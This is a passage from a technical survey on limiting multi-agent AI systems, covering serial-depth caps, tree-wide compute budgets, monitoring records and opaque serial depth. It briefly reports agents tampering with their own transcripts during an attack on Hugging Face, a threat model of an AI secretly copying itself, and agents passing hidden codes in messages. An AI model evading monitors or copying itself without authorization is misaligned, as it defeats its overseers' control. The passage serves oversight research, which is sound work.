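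| Model | Correct alone | Correct with subagents | Longest chain, in steps | Total steps ÷ longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.2% | 72.3% | 159 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.4% | 75.3% | 266 | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 71.2% | 294 | 1.44 |
| Ling-3-Flash, before training | 59.0% | 58.0% | 251 | 1.69 |
| Ling-3-Flash, after training | 66.5% | 73.5% | 244 | 1.71 |

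Four of the five gained between 6 and 9 points. The runs with and without subagents had the same allowance but may not have used the same amount of it, since the step and token counts cover only the runs with subagents.

The trees were surprisingly narrow. Even the most parallel one had only 1.71 times as many steps in total as in its longest chain, compared with about 34 times for the search of a hundred restaurants. The accuracy gain probably comes less from speed than from reducing what the lead agent has to read. Each subagent reads its own search results and returns a short report, so the lead agent's working memory doesn't fill up with raw web pages. That benefit should remain even if the subagents run one at a time, so a cap on how many run at once should not remove it.

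Training turned delegation from a small loss into a clear gain for Ling-3-Flash. Wu and colleagues rewarded only correct final answers, with no bonus for delegating or finishing sooner. Because a team can succeed despite a misleading report or fail despite a useful one, they had another model label each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. They did not penalize subagents with helpful reports for a wrong final answer, or reward those with harmful reports for a right one. This raised accuracy from 72.5% after an earlier stage of training to 73.5%, and shortened the longest chain from 403 steps to 244. When every subagent shared the team's reward, accuracy fell to 71.0%.

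Even after the better training, the labeling model classified 10% of the reports as harmful and only 32% as helpful. These results leave plenty of room for improvement, so measurements of how much one model gains from subagents may not hold for the next version.

### Why a team can be slower than one agent

Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *SquidAgent* that teams of agents often don't finish sooner than a single agent. They ran eight systems on nine large writing and programming tasks, all using the same Claude Sonnet model, and measured how many words of finished work each delivered per second. Claude Code, a single agent, averaged 17.2 words per second. Flow, which gives the parts of a task to parallel workers, averaged 13.4, and MacNet, whose agents draft and review in a network, averaged 15.9. Both also produced worse work, with Flow meeting 81% of the quality criteria and MacNet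 62%, compared with 97% for Claude Code.

Lin and colleagues attribute the lost time to two kinds of extra work. Each worker first has to rediscover information the lead agent already had, such as the decisions it made while planning. After the workers finish, someone has to fix mismatches between their parts, such as different names for the same thing. A single agent avoids both because it remembers what it decided and wrote earlier.

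Suppose a report has four chapters, each of which takes 1,000 tokens to write. An agent working alone writes all 4,000 tokens in sequence. Four agents working in parallel need only the time it takes to write 1,000 tokens, plus the time for rediscovery and repairs. If rediscovery and repairs take as long as writing another 3,000 tokens, the team saves no time.

Lin and colleagues built a system, SquidAgent, that decides before each stage of a task whether to split the work. It uses several workers only if it expects one agent to take more than 1.9 times as long as the workers would. It also reduces the two overheads of splitting work by starting each worker with a copy of the lead agent's whole conversation and having the lead agent write down shared conventions before the work begins. SquidAgent delivered 38.1 words per second, more than twice as many as Claude Code, and met 98% of the quality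 criteria.

Each of these features contributed to the speed. When Lin and colleagues removed them one at a time on four tasks, the average fell from 42.9 words per second to 29.1 when the system always split the work, 30.9 without the copied conversation, and 32.6 without the conventions. Working in parallel was slower for four appendices of a mathematics reference book, which had to refer closely to the chapters. SquidAgent delivered 34 to 41 words per second over the whole book when it wrote the appendices in parallel, and 45 to 51 when one agent wrote them in turn.

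Coordination overhead slows down many current systems, but Lin and colleagues more than doubled the output per second without changing the model. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on that overhead to limit an agent tree.

Their experiments also tested how well the model could predict how many tokens each of 59 subtasks would need and how long it would take. On a scale where 1 means the predictions ranked the subtasks perfectly and 0 means they did no better than chance, the token predictions scored 0.77 and the time predictions 0.16. An agent that tries to stay within its limits is therefore more likely to succeed with a token budget than with a deadline.

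### What remains when the total is fixed

The gains so far came from agents that were allowed to use more computation than a single agent would, or that may have used more. Cole and colleagues also tested parallel runs with the total held fixed. On five tasks, they ran Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol either once with the full time or twice with half the time each, submitting whichever short run did better on the provided cases. Over 1,440 runs, the single long run scored 5.7 points higher. It still scored 3.4 points higher when they chose the better short run in hindsight.

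In the same experiment, halving the time limit lowered a single agent's score by 9.7 points on average, and adding a second copy working in parallel recovered 4.0 of those points. The table gives the figures by task.

| Task | Points lost by halving the time | Points won back by a second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training a language model to handle longer texts | 17.8 | 5.1 |
| Designing an aircraft | about 14 | about 6 |
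| Designing concrete buildings | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Arranging a program so that it uses less memory at startup | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Filling cloud gaps in satellite images | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The second copy made up for nearly all of the lost time on the memory task, but less than a third on the training and building tasks. The aircraft task also limited each run to 12 practice flights for testing the design. Two short runs had 24 flights between them and still did worse than one long run with 12. The copies never shared what they learned, and Cole and colleagues did not test larger numbers of shorter runs, so a well-organized team might recover more.

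Older agents sometimes did better with many short attempts. Cole and colleagues cite RE-Bench, an earlier test of AI research skills by Hjalmar Wijk and others, in which some agents did best with many half-hour attempts and others with fewer two-hour attempts. An agent that makes little progress after the first half hour loses little by starting again, while one that can use a whole day loses more. Splitting up a fixed amount of time therefore probably hurts today's agents more than it hurt older ones.

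Handing work to a fresh agent did not help much either. In the follow-up, each new agent had another hour to work on a finished product, without notes from the agent that made it. Scores rose by half a point, which is within the margin of error. Progress had already slowed by the end of the original runs, so this result is weak evidence about relays that pass on unfinished work and good notes.

Splitting a fixed budget among agents also brings no clear benefit on questions that require reasoning rather than hours of engineering. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents with several kinds of team that have the same number of thinking tokens. Each question requires linking several facts, such as who directed a certain film and where that director was born. Across three model families, the single agents did as well as the teams or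 better.

*PACE* (2026) breaks down Tran and Kiela's results for this comparison by token budget. With 100 tokens, agents that debated the answer led single agents by 7.7 points, but neither had room to finish reasoning. Single agents led by 1.2 points with 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points with 1,000 to 10,000 tokens.

Information theory gives a reason to expect this. The data processing inequality implies that a report cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it summarizes, so each handover between agents can lose information but cannot add any. This argument is weaker when a single agent has too much material to use well, as may happen in the long web searches that Wu and colleagues studied.

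These results are encouraging for anyone setting a tree-wide token limit. They suggest that an agent tree cannot accomplish much more with a fixed budget by dividing it among more agents, except on tasks where one agent would lose track of its material.

### Which tasks gain and which lose

The gains from working in parallel differ most between tasks. Google's *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares one agent with four ways of organizing a team. The teams' results ranged from 80.8% better than the single agent, on financial analysis that divides into separate parts, to 70.0% worse, on planning tasks in which each action depends on those before it. Teams gained less where the single agent already did well, and errors spread further in teams where no central agent checked the others' work. *PACE* adds that on coding and command-line tasks the study matched the single agent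 and the teams by number of iterations, which does not guarantee that they used the same number of tokens.

In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models as leaders of subagents on eight kinds of task. The leader could not use tools or solve the task itself, so it had to delegate. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also did the tasks alone. The scores use a different measure for each task, and the teams did not have to spend the same amount as the single agent.

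| Task | Haiku alone | Haiku leading subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about many long documents | 16.1 | 40.4 |
| Writing long survey articles | 26.2 | 40.5 |
| Reviewing a paper from several perspectives | 65.4 | 78.2 |
| Solving hard mathematics problems | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| Filling in a large table from web searches | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| Exploring a map to find treasure | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Finding the cause of a computer failure | 3.2 | 2.0 |
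| Downloading a batch of files | 40.1 | 34.3 |

The largest gain came on the long documents, where each subagent can read a few of them and report back. The loss on failures is too small to mean much. The loss on downloads is more surprising, because a batch of files is very easy to divide. Subagents can still make such a task go worse, perhaps because the instructions and reports add more chances for mistakes than dividing the work removes.

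Gao and colleagues also measured how much time the teams saved. Their parallelism rate is the average number of subagents running at once, and their parallelism gain is the time the same work would take in sequence divided by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5, a model trained to lead swarms of subagents, had the highest rate but not the highest gain. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate number of subagents. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the leader avoids waiting and repeated work. An operator therefore can't judge how much a tree is getting done from the number of subagents running.

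A language model graded how well each leader divided the task, assigned the parts and combined the answers, and the grades for combining were consistently the lowest. On most of the tasks, spending more money did not reliably raise the score. Subagents can multiply the number of searches a tree of agents performs, but the final answer still depends on how well one agent picks out what matters from their reports.

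## Setting a limit on serial steps

A limit on serial depth caps the longest chain of dependent steps in an agent tree. Faster hardware lets agents take more steps within a wall-clock limit, but it does not change how many steps a serial-depth limit allows.

To enforce the limit during a run, the operator's software can number every step. A step that uses no earlier result is number 1, and any other step is numbered one higher than the highest-numbered step whose result it uses. In the restaurant search, handing out the work is number 1, all ten searches are number 2, and the summary is number 3. If the limit is 20, the software blocks any step that would be number 21. The software has to keep each result's number with the result, so that a subagent continues from the number of the step that started it, and an agent that reads a file continues from the number of the step that wrote it. Otherwise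 the count would restart with each subagent, as it does under a per-agent limit.

This limit restricts long chains of dependent reasoning, which some problems probably need however many agents work on them. It also restricts how often the agents can react to the world. Suppose an agent is negotiating a price by email under a limit of 20 steps. Each reply takes at least one step, so the agent can send at most 20 messages in one conversation. A hundred copies can negotiate with a hundred suppliers, but they can still send each supplier at most 20 messages. To carry out a harmful plan while people are trying to stop it, agents would probably need to react to those people many times.

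### How Kimi K2.5 counts serial steps

The Chinese company Moonshot AI limited serial steps for a different reason, which was to make groups of agents finish sooner. It trained its model Kimi K2.5 to lead what it calls an agent swarm, and the Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, measure the length of a run in critical steps. They divide a run into stages. In each stage, the lead agent either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents and waits for all of them. A stage counts as the lead agent's own steps, usually one, plus the steps of the slowest subagent in the group:

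critical steps = sum over all stages of (lead agent's steps + slowest subagent's steps)

Suppose a lead agent sends three subagents to look up restaurants, then sends two more to check the menus of its top choices, and finally writes a summary.

| Stage | Lead agent's steps | Each subagent's steps | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up restaurants | 1 | 4, 6 and 9 | 10 | 20 |
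| Check menus | 1 | 3 and 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Write the summary | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Whole run | 3 | 27 | 17 | 30 |

If the lead agent divided the first stage more evenly, into 6, 6 and 7 steps, the number of critical steps would fall from 17 to 15. If it instead added 50 subagents to that stage, each taking 9 steps, the run would still have 17 critical steps, but total steps would rise from 30 to 480.

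The formula works when the lead agent has one level of subagents and waits for them to finish. If subagents can start their own subagents, the entry for each subagent should be its own number of critical steps, calculated the same way. If the lead agent can keep working while its subagents run, the formula no longer works, but numbering each step still gives the right depth.

### What training under a serial budget teaches

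The Kimi Team trained the lead agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. They kept the subagents fixed and treated their reports as information from outside, like search results. This arrangement avoids having to divide the credit for a right answer among them. The lead agent's reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (reward for starting subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

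Each of the first two parts addresses a failure that the Kimi Team name. In serial collapse, the lead agent does everything alone and never learns that delegation could help. Rewarding it for starting subagents counters this, but can lead to spurious parallelism, in which the lead agent starts many subagents without dividing the task usefully. A budget of critical steps does little to discourage that, because useless subagents add nothing to the count as long as they finish before the slowest one, so the reward for finished subtasks is meant to discourage it instead. Both bonuses shrank to zero during training so that the final model would be optimized only for good results.

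The budget still favored parallel work because the Kimi Team limited critical steps, not total steps, in both training and evaluation. They also wrote practice tasks that were hard to finish in sequence within the budget, such as searching many independent sources or reading long documents. The team never instructed the model to work in parallel, but its use of parallel subagents and its accuracy both rose during training.

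The swarm did better than a single K2.5 agent on all three tests that the Kimi Team report. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts from the web, the item-level F1 score rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. This score combines the share of collected items that are correct with the share of required items found. On an in-house test of tasks designed to suit swarms, the score rose from 41.6 to 58.3. On BrowseComp, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 78.4%, but a single agent that discarded its history whenever its working memory filled up reached 74.9%. Most of the gain on BrowseComp may therefore have come from keeping the lead agent's memory clear. This also seems to explain the gains Wu and colleagues measured on the same test.

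The swarm saved more time on harder targets. On WideSearch, it was three times as fast as the single agent at reaching an F1 score of 30% and 4.5 times as fast at reaching 70%.

These results should concern anyone who wants to restrict how much an agent searches. Training agents under a serial limit rewards them for moving work off the longest chain and into parallel branches, where the limit does not count it. A trained agent then searches more within the same limit than an untrained one would. It may also keep splitting work into parallel branches where this is of little use. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other leader but did not save the most time.

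### The same incentive inside a single model

*Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar reward to the reasoning of one small language model. A model normally writes its reasoning one token after another. Parason trains the model to mark parts that can run side by side, and the software then hands those parts to parallel workers. The longest path through the reasoning counts only the longest branch of each parallel part.

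Parason's reward is about 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer scores higher if a larger share of its tokens is in parallel branches, and in some runs it scores somewhat lower if its longest path is longer than average. It also gets a capped bonus that grows with 1 − *L*/*N*, where *L* is the number of tokens on the longest path and *N* is the total number. If *L* is 10,000 and *N* is 20,000, this quantity is 0.5. If the model writes another 20,000 tokens in parallel branches and the longest path stays the same length, it rises to 0.75. Until the bonus reaches its cap, it therefore rewards extra parallel work even when the answer arrives no sooner. Unlike K2.5's early bonus for starting subagents, it is given only for correct answers.

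Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, with limits on the length of the longest path. The table compares three versions of the model. One only imitated examples of parallel reasoning. The other two also went through reinforcement learning, one with a small bonus for dividing problems into subtasks and the other with a large bonus.

| Longest path allowed | Imitation only | Small bonus | Large bonus |
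|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 16.8% | 16.7% | 34.7% |
| 8,192 tokens | 41.8% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| 16,384 tokens | 66.8% | 68.0% | 74.4% |
| 24,576 tokens | 70.2% | 73.2% | 75.7% |

The large bonus helped most under the two tightest limits. At 2,048 tokens it doubled the accuracy, while reinforcement learning with the small bonus made no difference. The improvement therefore seems to come from the incentive to work in parallel. A tight serial limit may hold back an ordinary model much more than one trained this way, in which case an operator who tests the limit on the ordinary model would overestimate its effect on the trained one.

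The extra breadth is still modest. Parason's models wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens in total as on the longest path, roughly the same ratio as Wu and colleagues found in the most parallel agent trees they measured. On the hardest problems, the models wrote 50,300 tokens in total, including 29,000 on the longest path.

### Keeping a record of what waited for what

A serial limit needs more detailed monitoring than a deadline. Depth depends on which results each step used, so a log of each agent's steps isn't enough. Chenchen Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, proposes recording a run as a graph of events, including starting a subagent, sending a message, using a tool, returning a result and deciding to stop. The survey comes with a file format for these records and a program that checks them for validity. Zhang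 designed the format for research on training, but an operator needs this kind of graph to find the longest chain of dependent steps.

Any such record will omit some connections between steps, for example when one agent reads a web page that another has edited. A cautious operator can assume that each step used the results of every step that finished before it started. This requires only start and end times, and it never underestimates the depth as long as agents take in new information only at the start of a step. It can overestimate the depth, however. If only four subagents can run at once, the ten restaurant searches take three rounds, so this method gives a depth of 5 when the true depth is 3.

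The record should come from software that the agents cannot change. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by the evaluation organization METR into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Models involved in the attack were motivated to tamper with their own transcripts. A gateway that handles every request to a model is a suitable place to keep the record. The Kimi Team use a gateway to log requests from outside software during training, in a system that manages up to 100,000 agent tasks at once, so logging on this scale appears practical.

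### Serial work hidden inside a step

Even a perfect record of steps leaves out the serial work inside each one, such as a long simulation or a program that responds to thousands of events without calling the model again. The operator can cap each command's running time and count that time toward the step limit. If a typical step takes ten seconds, a one-minute command could count as six steps. The operator should treat background programs the same way, and if a command calls a language model, the gateway should number those calls like any others.

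The model's own reasoning also adds depth. If it writes 10,000 tokens before acting, that step contains a chain a hundred times longer than if it writes 100. Counting tokens along the longest path, as Parason does, captures this difference.

Producing each token takes one pass through the model, and that pass is a chain of calculations, none of which appears as text. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose measuring opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of calculations that a model can perform without producing something a person could read. They define this length as the number of layers in the shallowest reasonably sized circuit of simple operations that could do the calculation. Operations that can happen at the same time can share a layer, so adding 1,024 numbers takes only ten layers,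 because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is impractical, but any circuit that does the same calculation gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate bounds of 4,490 layers for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest. Their free calculator gives bounds about 28% higher, but takes seconds instead of hours of work by hand.

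If the largest Gemma 3 model takes 50 steps in a row and writes 2,000 tokens in each, the whole chain can be up to about 1.2 billion operations long. But if its tokens are readable, the model can perform at most 11,662 of those operations in a row before it writes something a person can read.

Other designs remove this protection. Some experimental models use latent reasoning, which means they feed their internal numbers back into themselves instead of writing words. A thousand rounds make the opaque serial depth a thousand times larger, but a token counter may not count any of them. If a model can also save its internal numbers, it can continue the chain in later sessions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the model's design then sets no limit on the chain's length.

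The measure depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts many tokens at once and refines them over several passes, carrying both draft text and internal numbers from one pass to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate that its opaque serial depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people can interpret what it carries between passes. If they cannot, it is roughly 48 times as large in the worst case, although the model usually stops after 12 to 16 passes.

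Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, propose a stricter test of whether output is readable, which a developer can apply before training. Output passes only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images. The developer must also not have added new symbols that have no meaning to people, or altered the model so that it treats the output as some other kind of data. By this test, no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

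The test also applies to agent trees. Messages in ordinary text add nothing to the opaque depth, so a swarm that communicates in text has no more opaque depth than one pass through its deepest model. If agents exchange internal numbers instead, the longest chain of those exchanges counts toward the depth. Sheffield and colleagues leave out any computer that the agents reach through tool calls, so a cap on running time is still needed.

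A low opaque serial depth does not guarantee readable reasoning. If a model's text becomes garbled during training, its depth score stays the same, because Sheffield and colleagues wanted a figure that developers could know in advance. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of GPT-6 Astra is less than twice that of GPT-4, yet OpenAI found Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of its previous models. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed but say the cause is unclear. An operator should therefore ask the developer for both the model's opaque serial depth and evidence that people can follow what it writes.

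### Whether readable messages make breadth safe

This readability is part of the case for a serial limit. Sheffield and colleagues argue that some of the most worrying things an AI system could do, such as secretly setting up an unauthorized copy of itself inside the company that built it, seem to require a lot of sequential reasoning. A system can consider many strategies in parallel, but it probably has to develop one of them eventually and revise it as problems appear. If its opaque serial depth is low, that reasoning has to pass through text. A limit on steps then caps how long the reasoning can be, and parallel agents can combine their work only through messages that a person could inspect.

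Sheffield and colleagues accept that a system could do some harmful things without much hidden reasoning. A serial limit also hardly slows a search made up of separate guesses, and models seem to search this way on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues examined how nine models reasoned about Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Depending on the model, 50.6% to 76.1% of the steps that could run in parallel were competing attempts at the same thing rather than separate parts of the problem. The share was lower for every model on a set of mathematics problems. The figures for the commercial models come from summaries, because their developers hide the full reasoning.

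A limit on serial steps can also allow a run to produce more text than a person can easily read. Moonshot has reported runs with up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for K2.5, and up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6, according to Chenchen Zhang, who notes that these figures have no independent confirmation. If 300 subagents split 4,000 steps equally and ran at the same time, each would take only 13 or 14 steps, so the run could fit within a serial limit of 20. At one minute per step, a person would need about 67 hours to read it.

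Reading only the messages between agents would be faster but would reveal less. K2.5's subagents return only task-relevant results, without explaining how they got them. A monitor therefore needs access to each subagent's full record, even if it reads only a sample.

Messages can also carry information that a human reader would miss. Sheffield and colleagues describe a test for this in a model's own reasoning. Another model rewrites the text so that only its ordinary meaning remains, and the experimenters check whether the first model performs as well as before. If it does, it probably wasn't relying on a hidden code. Rewriting a model's reasoning repeatedly takes a lot of compute, because the model has to process the changed text each time. Testing reports from subagents should take less compute, since the software can rewrite each report once, before the lead agent reads it. The test could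 still miss a code that agents use only rarely, and an untrustworthy rewriting model could preserve the code.

An operator who wants people to read everything has to limit breadth as well as depth. Limiting how many agents run at once is enough if the operator also uses the cautious count, which treats every step as depending on everything that finished before it started. Steps at the same depth must then overlap in time, so each depth can have only as many steps as there are agents running at once. With a depth limit of 20 and at most ten agents at once, a run can have no more than 200 steps. At a minute per step, one person could read them all in three hours and 20 minutes.

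## Setting a limit on total computation that covers every subagent

A limit on total computation restricts both wide and deep agent trees. If a tree may take 200 steps in all, its agents can use them in one chain of 200 steps or in a hundred chains of two steps each.

To set the limit, the operator chooses a unit of computation, keeps one count for the original agent and all its descendants, and takes each subagent's allowance out of its parent's. During the run, the operator's software reserves computation for each action before the action starts, and stops every descendant when the total allowance runs out.

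### Choosing the unit

No meter counts every operation in an agent tree, so the operator has to count a quantity that grows with the number of operations. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes formal agent budgets that can cover tokens, calls to outside services, rounds of work, web searches, computing time and money. A budget can set several limits at once, such as 100,000 tokens and $5, and the agent has to stop when it reaches any of them.

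Tokens are the easiest unit for measuring the models' own work, because providers report them for every call. But a token takes more computation on a large model than on a small one, and an agent usually rereads its whole conversation at every step. If the conversation grows by 1,000 tokens a step, one agent reads 1,275,000 tokens over 50 steps, while five subagents that take ten steps each read 275,000 in total. The same token budget therefore allows more steps when an agent splits its work among subagents.

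A money cap measures large and small models on the same scale, but the amount of computation it allows depends on prices. If a provider halves its prices, the same cap allows twice as much. Microsoft's TokenOps, a system for controlling the cost of agent runs, can switch a run to a cheaper model once it has spent about 80% of its budget. That saves money, but it also lets the agents search more with what is left. A money cap can also miss some models. Docker's *Budget*, a manual page for its agent software, warns that a model with no listed price adds nothing to the total.

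Processor time covers the programs that agents run, which token counts leave out, but it doesn't cover a model that runs on its developer's servers. The number of operations would fit the definition of total computation best. A common estimate for a model is two operations per token for each parameter (adjustable number) it uses. Developers of leading commercial models rarely publish how many parameters their models use, so most operators have to limit tokens for the models and processor time for the programs.

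### One counter for the whole tree

Microsoft found a bug when it tested TokenOps on a research agent and a summarizing agent that ran as separate programs. The run had a cap of $2, but each program counted only its own spending, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count into one ledger that both programs read and update. Docker also charges every subagent to the same budget, because with separate allowances a run could spend its cap many times over just by starting more subagents.

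The operator also needs a way to identify which calls belong to the tree. Many gateways count spending by account key, but one run can use several keys, and unrelated runs can share one. TokenOps attaches a run identifier to every call, even when the call comes from another program or goes to another provider. An operator using this method should have the gateway reject any call without an identifier, since a subagent's calls would otherwise not count toward the limit if they lacked one.

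A shared count can also expose a problem when each call looks harmless on its own. Ye and Tan cite a case from late 2025 in which two of four research agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, running up a $47,000 bill.

### Taking each allowance out of the parent's

One shared counter is enough to limit the total computation of an agent and all its subagents, but a single runaway subagent could use up the whole allowance. Giving each subagent a separate allowance prevents this, provided that a parent's own use plus its children's allowances never exceeds the parent's allowance.

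Suppose the first agent has a limit of 100,000 tokens and gives 30,000 to each of two subagents. It can then use at most 40,000 itself. If one subagent gives 20,000 of its 30,000 to a helper, it keeps 10,000, and the limit for all the agents together is still 100,000.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) proves by induction that the rule limits the total computation of an agent tree of any shape. For any agent, let *B* be its allowance, *c* its own use, and *T* the total used by the agent and all its descendants. The claim is that *T* ≤ *B* for every agent.

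- If an agent has no subagents, then *T* = *c*, and the rule requires *c* ≤ *B*.
- If an agent has subagents, suppose the claim already holds for each of them, so that *T*ᵢ ≤ *B*ᵢ for subagent *i*. Then *T* = *c* + Σ*T*ᵢ ≤ *c* + Σ*B*ᵢ ≤ *B*, where the last step is the conservation rule.

The claim holds for each agent in turn, from the lowest up to the first, whose allowance is the budget for the whole tree. The tree therefore stays within that budget however many subagents or levels it has. Under this rule, the earlier tree of 111 agents could take 50 steps in all, instead of 5,550.

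The tokens a subagent used still count toward the total limit after it finishes. If it was given 30,000 tokens and used 12,000, its parent gets back only the remaining 18,000. If the parent got back all 30,000, it could keep starting subagents one after another forever.

The rule has to hold separately for every unit, such as tokens or rounds. In an example from Talluri and colleagues, a lead agent has 500,000 tokens and 30 rounds, and its three subagents together receive 160,000 tokens and all 30 rounds. Under a strict reading of the rule, the lead agent then has plenty of tokens left but no rounds to use them in. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% of the budget for coordination and surprises. They would divide the rest either equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each part, or according to what the agents request, up to a cap.

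Some systems use a weaker rule that looks similar. In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), an agent's ceilings, including one on computing cost, can only shrink as it delegates. That limits each chain of delegation, but it does not by itself limit the total used by sibling subagents. Ten subagents with ceilings of 90,000 tokens each could use 900,000, even though every ceiling is below their parent's 100,000. The same mistake is possible when a parent tells each subagent how much of the budget remains. If 60,000 tokens remain and three subagents each receive that figure as their allowance, they can use 180,000.

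### Setting aside the cost before each call

The proof assumes that no agent uses more than its allowance, which is hard to enforce. Ye and Tan tested their framework on 50 research topics, using one agent to gather material, one to analyze it and one to write a report. In one trial, an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it. If the other two agents had used the remaining 60,000 tokens of the 100,000-token budget, the team would have used 116,000. Ye and Tan report no violations of conservation because they checked how the budget was divided, and the allowances never added up to more than the total.

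A call's token count is usually available only when the call ends, and Ye and Tan's software checks the total between actions. An agent that has used 39,000 of its 40,000 tokens would pass the check, and if its next call read 12,000 tokens and wrote 5,000, its total would reach 56,000. In a tree of agents, every agent may have a call in progress when the budget runs out, so a hundred agents making calls of that size could exceed it by up to 1.7 million tokens.

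The software can enforce the limit by reserving tokens before each call. It counts or estimates the tokens the call will read and adds the maximum the model may write, which most providers let the caller set. If the total is more than what remains of the limit, the software refuses the call. Otherwise, it reserves that amount and returns any unused tokens after the call. Because the software never reserves more than the limit, total use stays within it as long as no call uses more than was reserved for it.

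Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested this method against five existing ways of limiting agents. Three counted steps or turns, and two added up spending after each call. With a cap of two cents, all five overshot in 30 of 30 runs, while Khan's method never did. The runs used settings that make a model's output nearly identical each time, so they are closer to one demonstration than to 30 separate tests. Khan's method also stayed within its caps in another 160 runs with more varied output.

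Charging for calls in advance leaves some of the budget unused. Khan's default estimate sets aside four to six times what a call actually costs. Asking the provider for an exact token count nearly eliminates the excess but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. In a trial with 40 tasks and a five-cent cap, the software completed 22 tasks, refused 18, and spent just over four cents.

The guarantee also fails if the provider underreports usage, raises its prices during a run, or ignores the cap on output. According to Khan, the cap does not cover the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer, although providers charge for it. For those models, Khan recommends relying first on the provider's own limits on reasoning and using advance charges only as a backup.

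### When subagents spend at the same moment

Even one shared counter can fail if several agents use it at once. Suppose three agents check it before any of them has used any of the budget. Each sees enough left for its own call, so all three go ahead, even if their calls together exceed the limit. Programmers call this a race because the result depends on which agent acts first.

Khan cataloged 63 confirmed budget overruns from the public bug reports of 21 agent projects between 2023 and 2026. The catalog's other 47 entries are mostly feature requests and gaps that maintainers acknowledged. Eleven of the 110 entries involve this kind of race between delegated agents. The catalog shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is, because Khan searched for projects with budget problems. A second person who sorted the entries by cause agreed with Khan only moderately.

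To reproduce the race, Khan ran three subagents at once, each making one call that cost 23 thousandths of a cent. The software estimated the cost of each call at 31 thousandths of a cent.

| How the subagents share the budget | Budget | Runs over budget | Subagents that ran | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no coordination | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared counter, one subagent at a time | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 23 |
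| Separate allowances of 20 | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate allowances of 33 | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 | 69 |

In the second version, a lock lets only one subagent use the counter at a time, and each must reserve 31 units before making its call. The first reservation leaves 29 units, so the software refuses the other two subagents. If they had waited for the first call to finish, 37 units would have been available, enough for one more call. Separate allowances avoid the race without a lock, but with a budget of 60, each share was too small for one call. A lock also prevented every overshoot in another programming language.

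A lock works only if programmers remember to use it. Khan therefore wrote the budget in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects programs that copy the budget or reuse it after giving it away. The Rust version stayed within the cap, as a correct lock did, but a faulty version of it would not run.

Locks are harder to use when agents run on different machines. By default, TokenOps checks a local copy of the count and updates the shared ledger after the call, which saves time but allows agents to act on an outdated count. A strict check has to read the shared ledger before every call, and the extra delay is usually worth it for a safety limit.

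### When a reply never arrives

Software that sets money aside needs a rule for what to do when a call never returns. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) explain the danger using the example of a two-payment budget split between two workers.

1. Worker B makes its payment.
2. Worker A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
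3. After a timeout, the software assumes that worker A has failed and returns its share to the parent.
4. Worker B receives that share and makes another payment.
5. Worker A's original payment goes through.

The workers have now made three requests on a budget for two, although each decision looked reasonable at the time. A longer timeout would not solve the problem, because when it expires the software still cannot determine whether the request failed or succeeded with a delayed reply. Returning the request's allowance to the budget is safe only if it failed.

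Zhu and Wang keep the money reserved until someone can prove what happened. Once the software has a receipt, it counts the reserved amount as spent. It refunds the amount only with proof that the payment did not happen and that the receiving service will refuse the old request if it arrives later. Without a receipt or that proof, the software keeps the amount reserved or writes it off permanently.

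If a parent agent loses contact with a subagent's machine, the subagent may still be working. The parent should not give the subagent's tokens to a replacement, because both could then use them and exceed the total limit. The operator can either shut down the old machine and count only the tokens the subagent used, or count its whole allowance as used.

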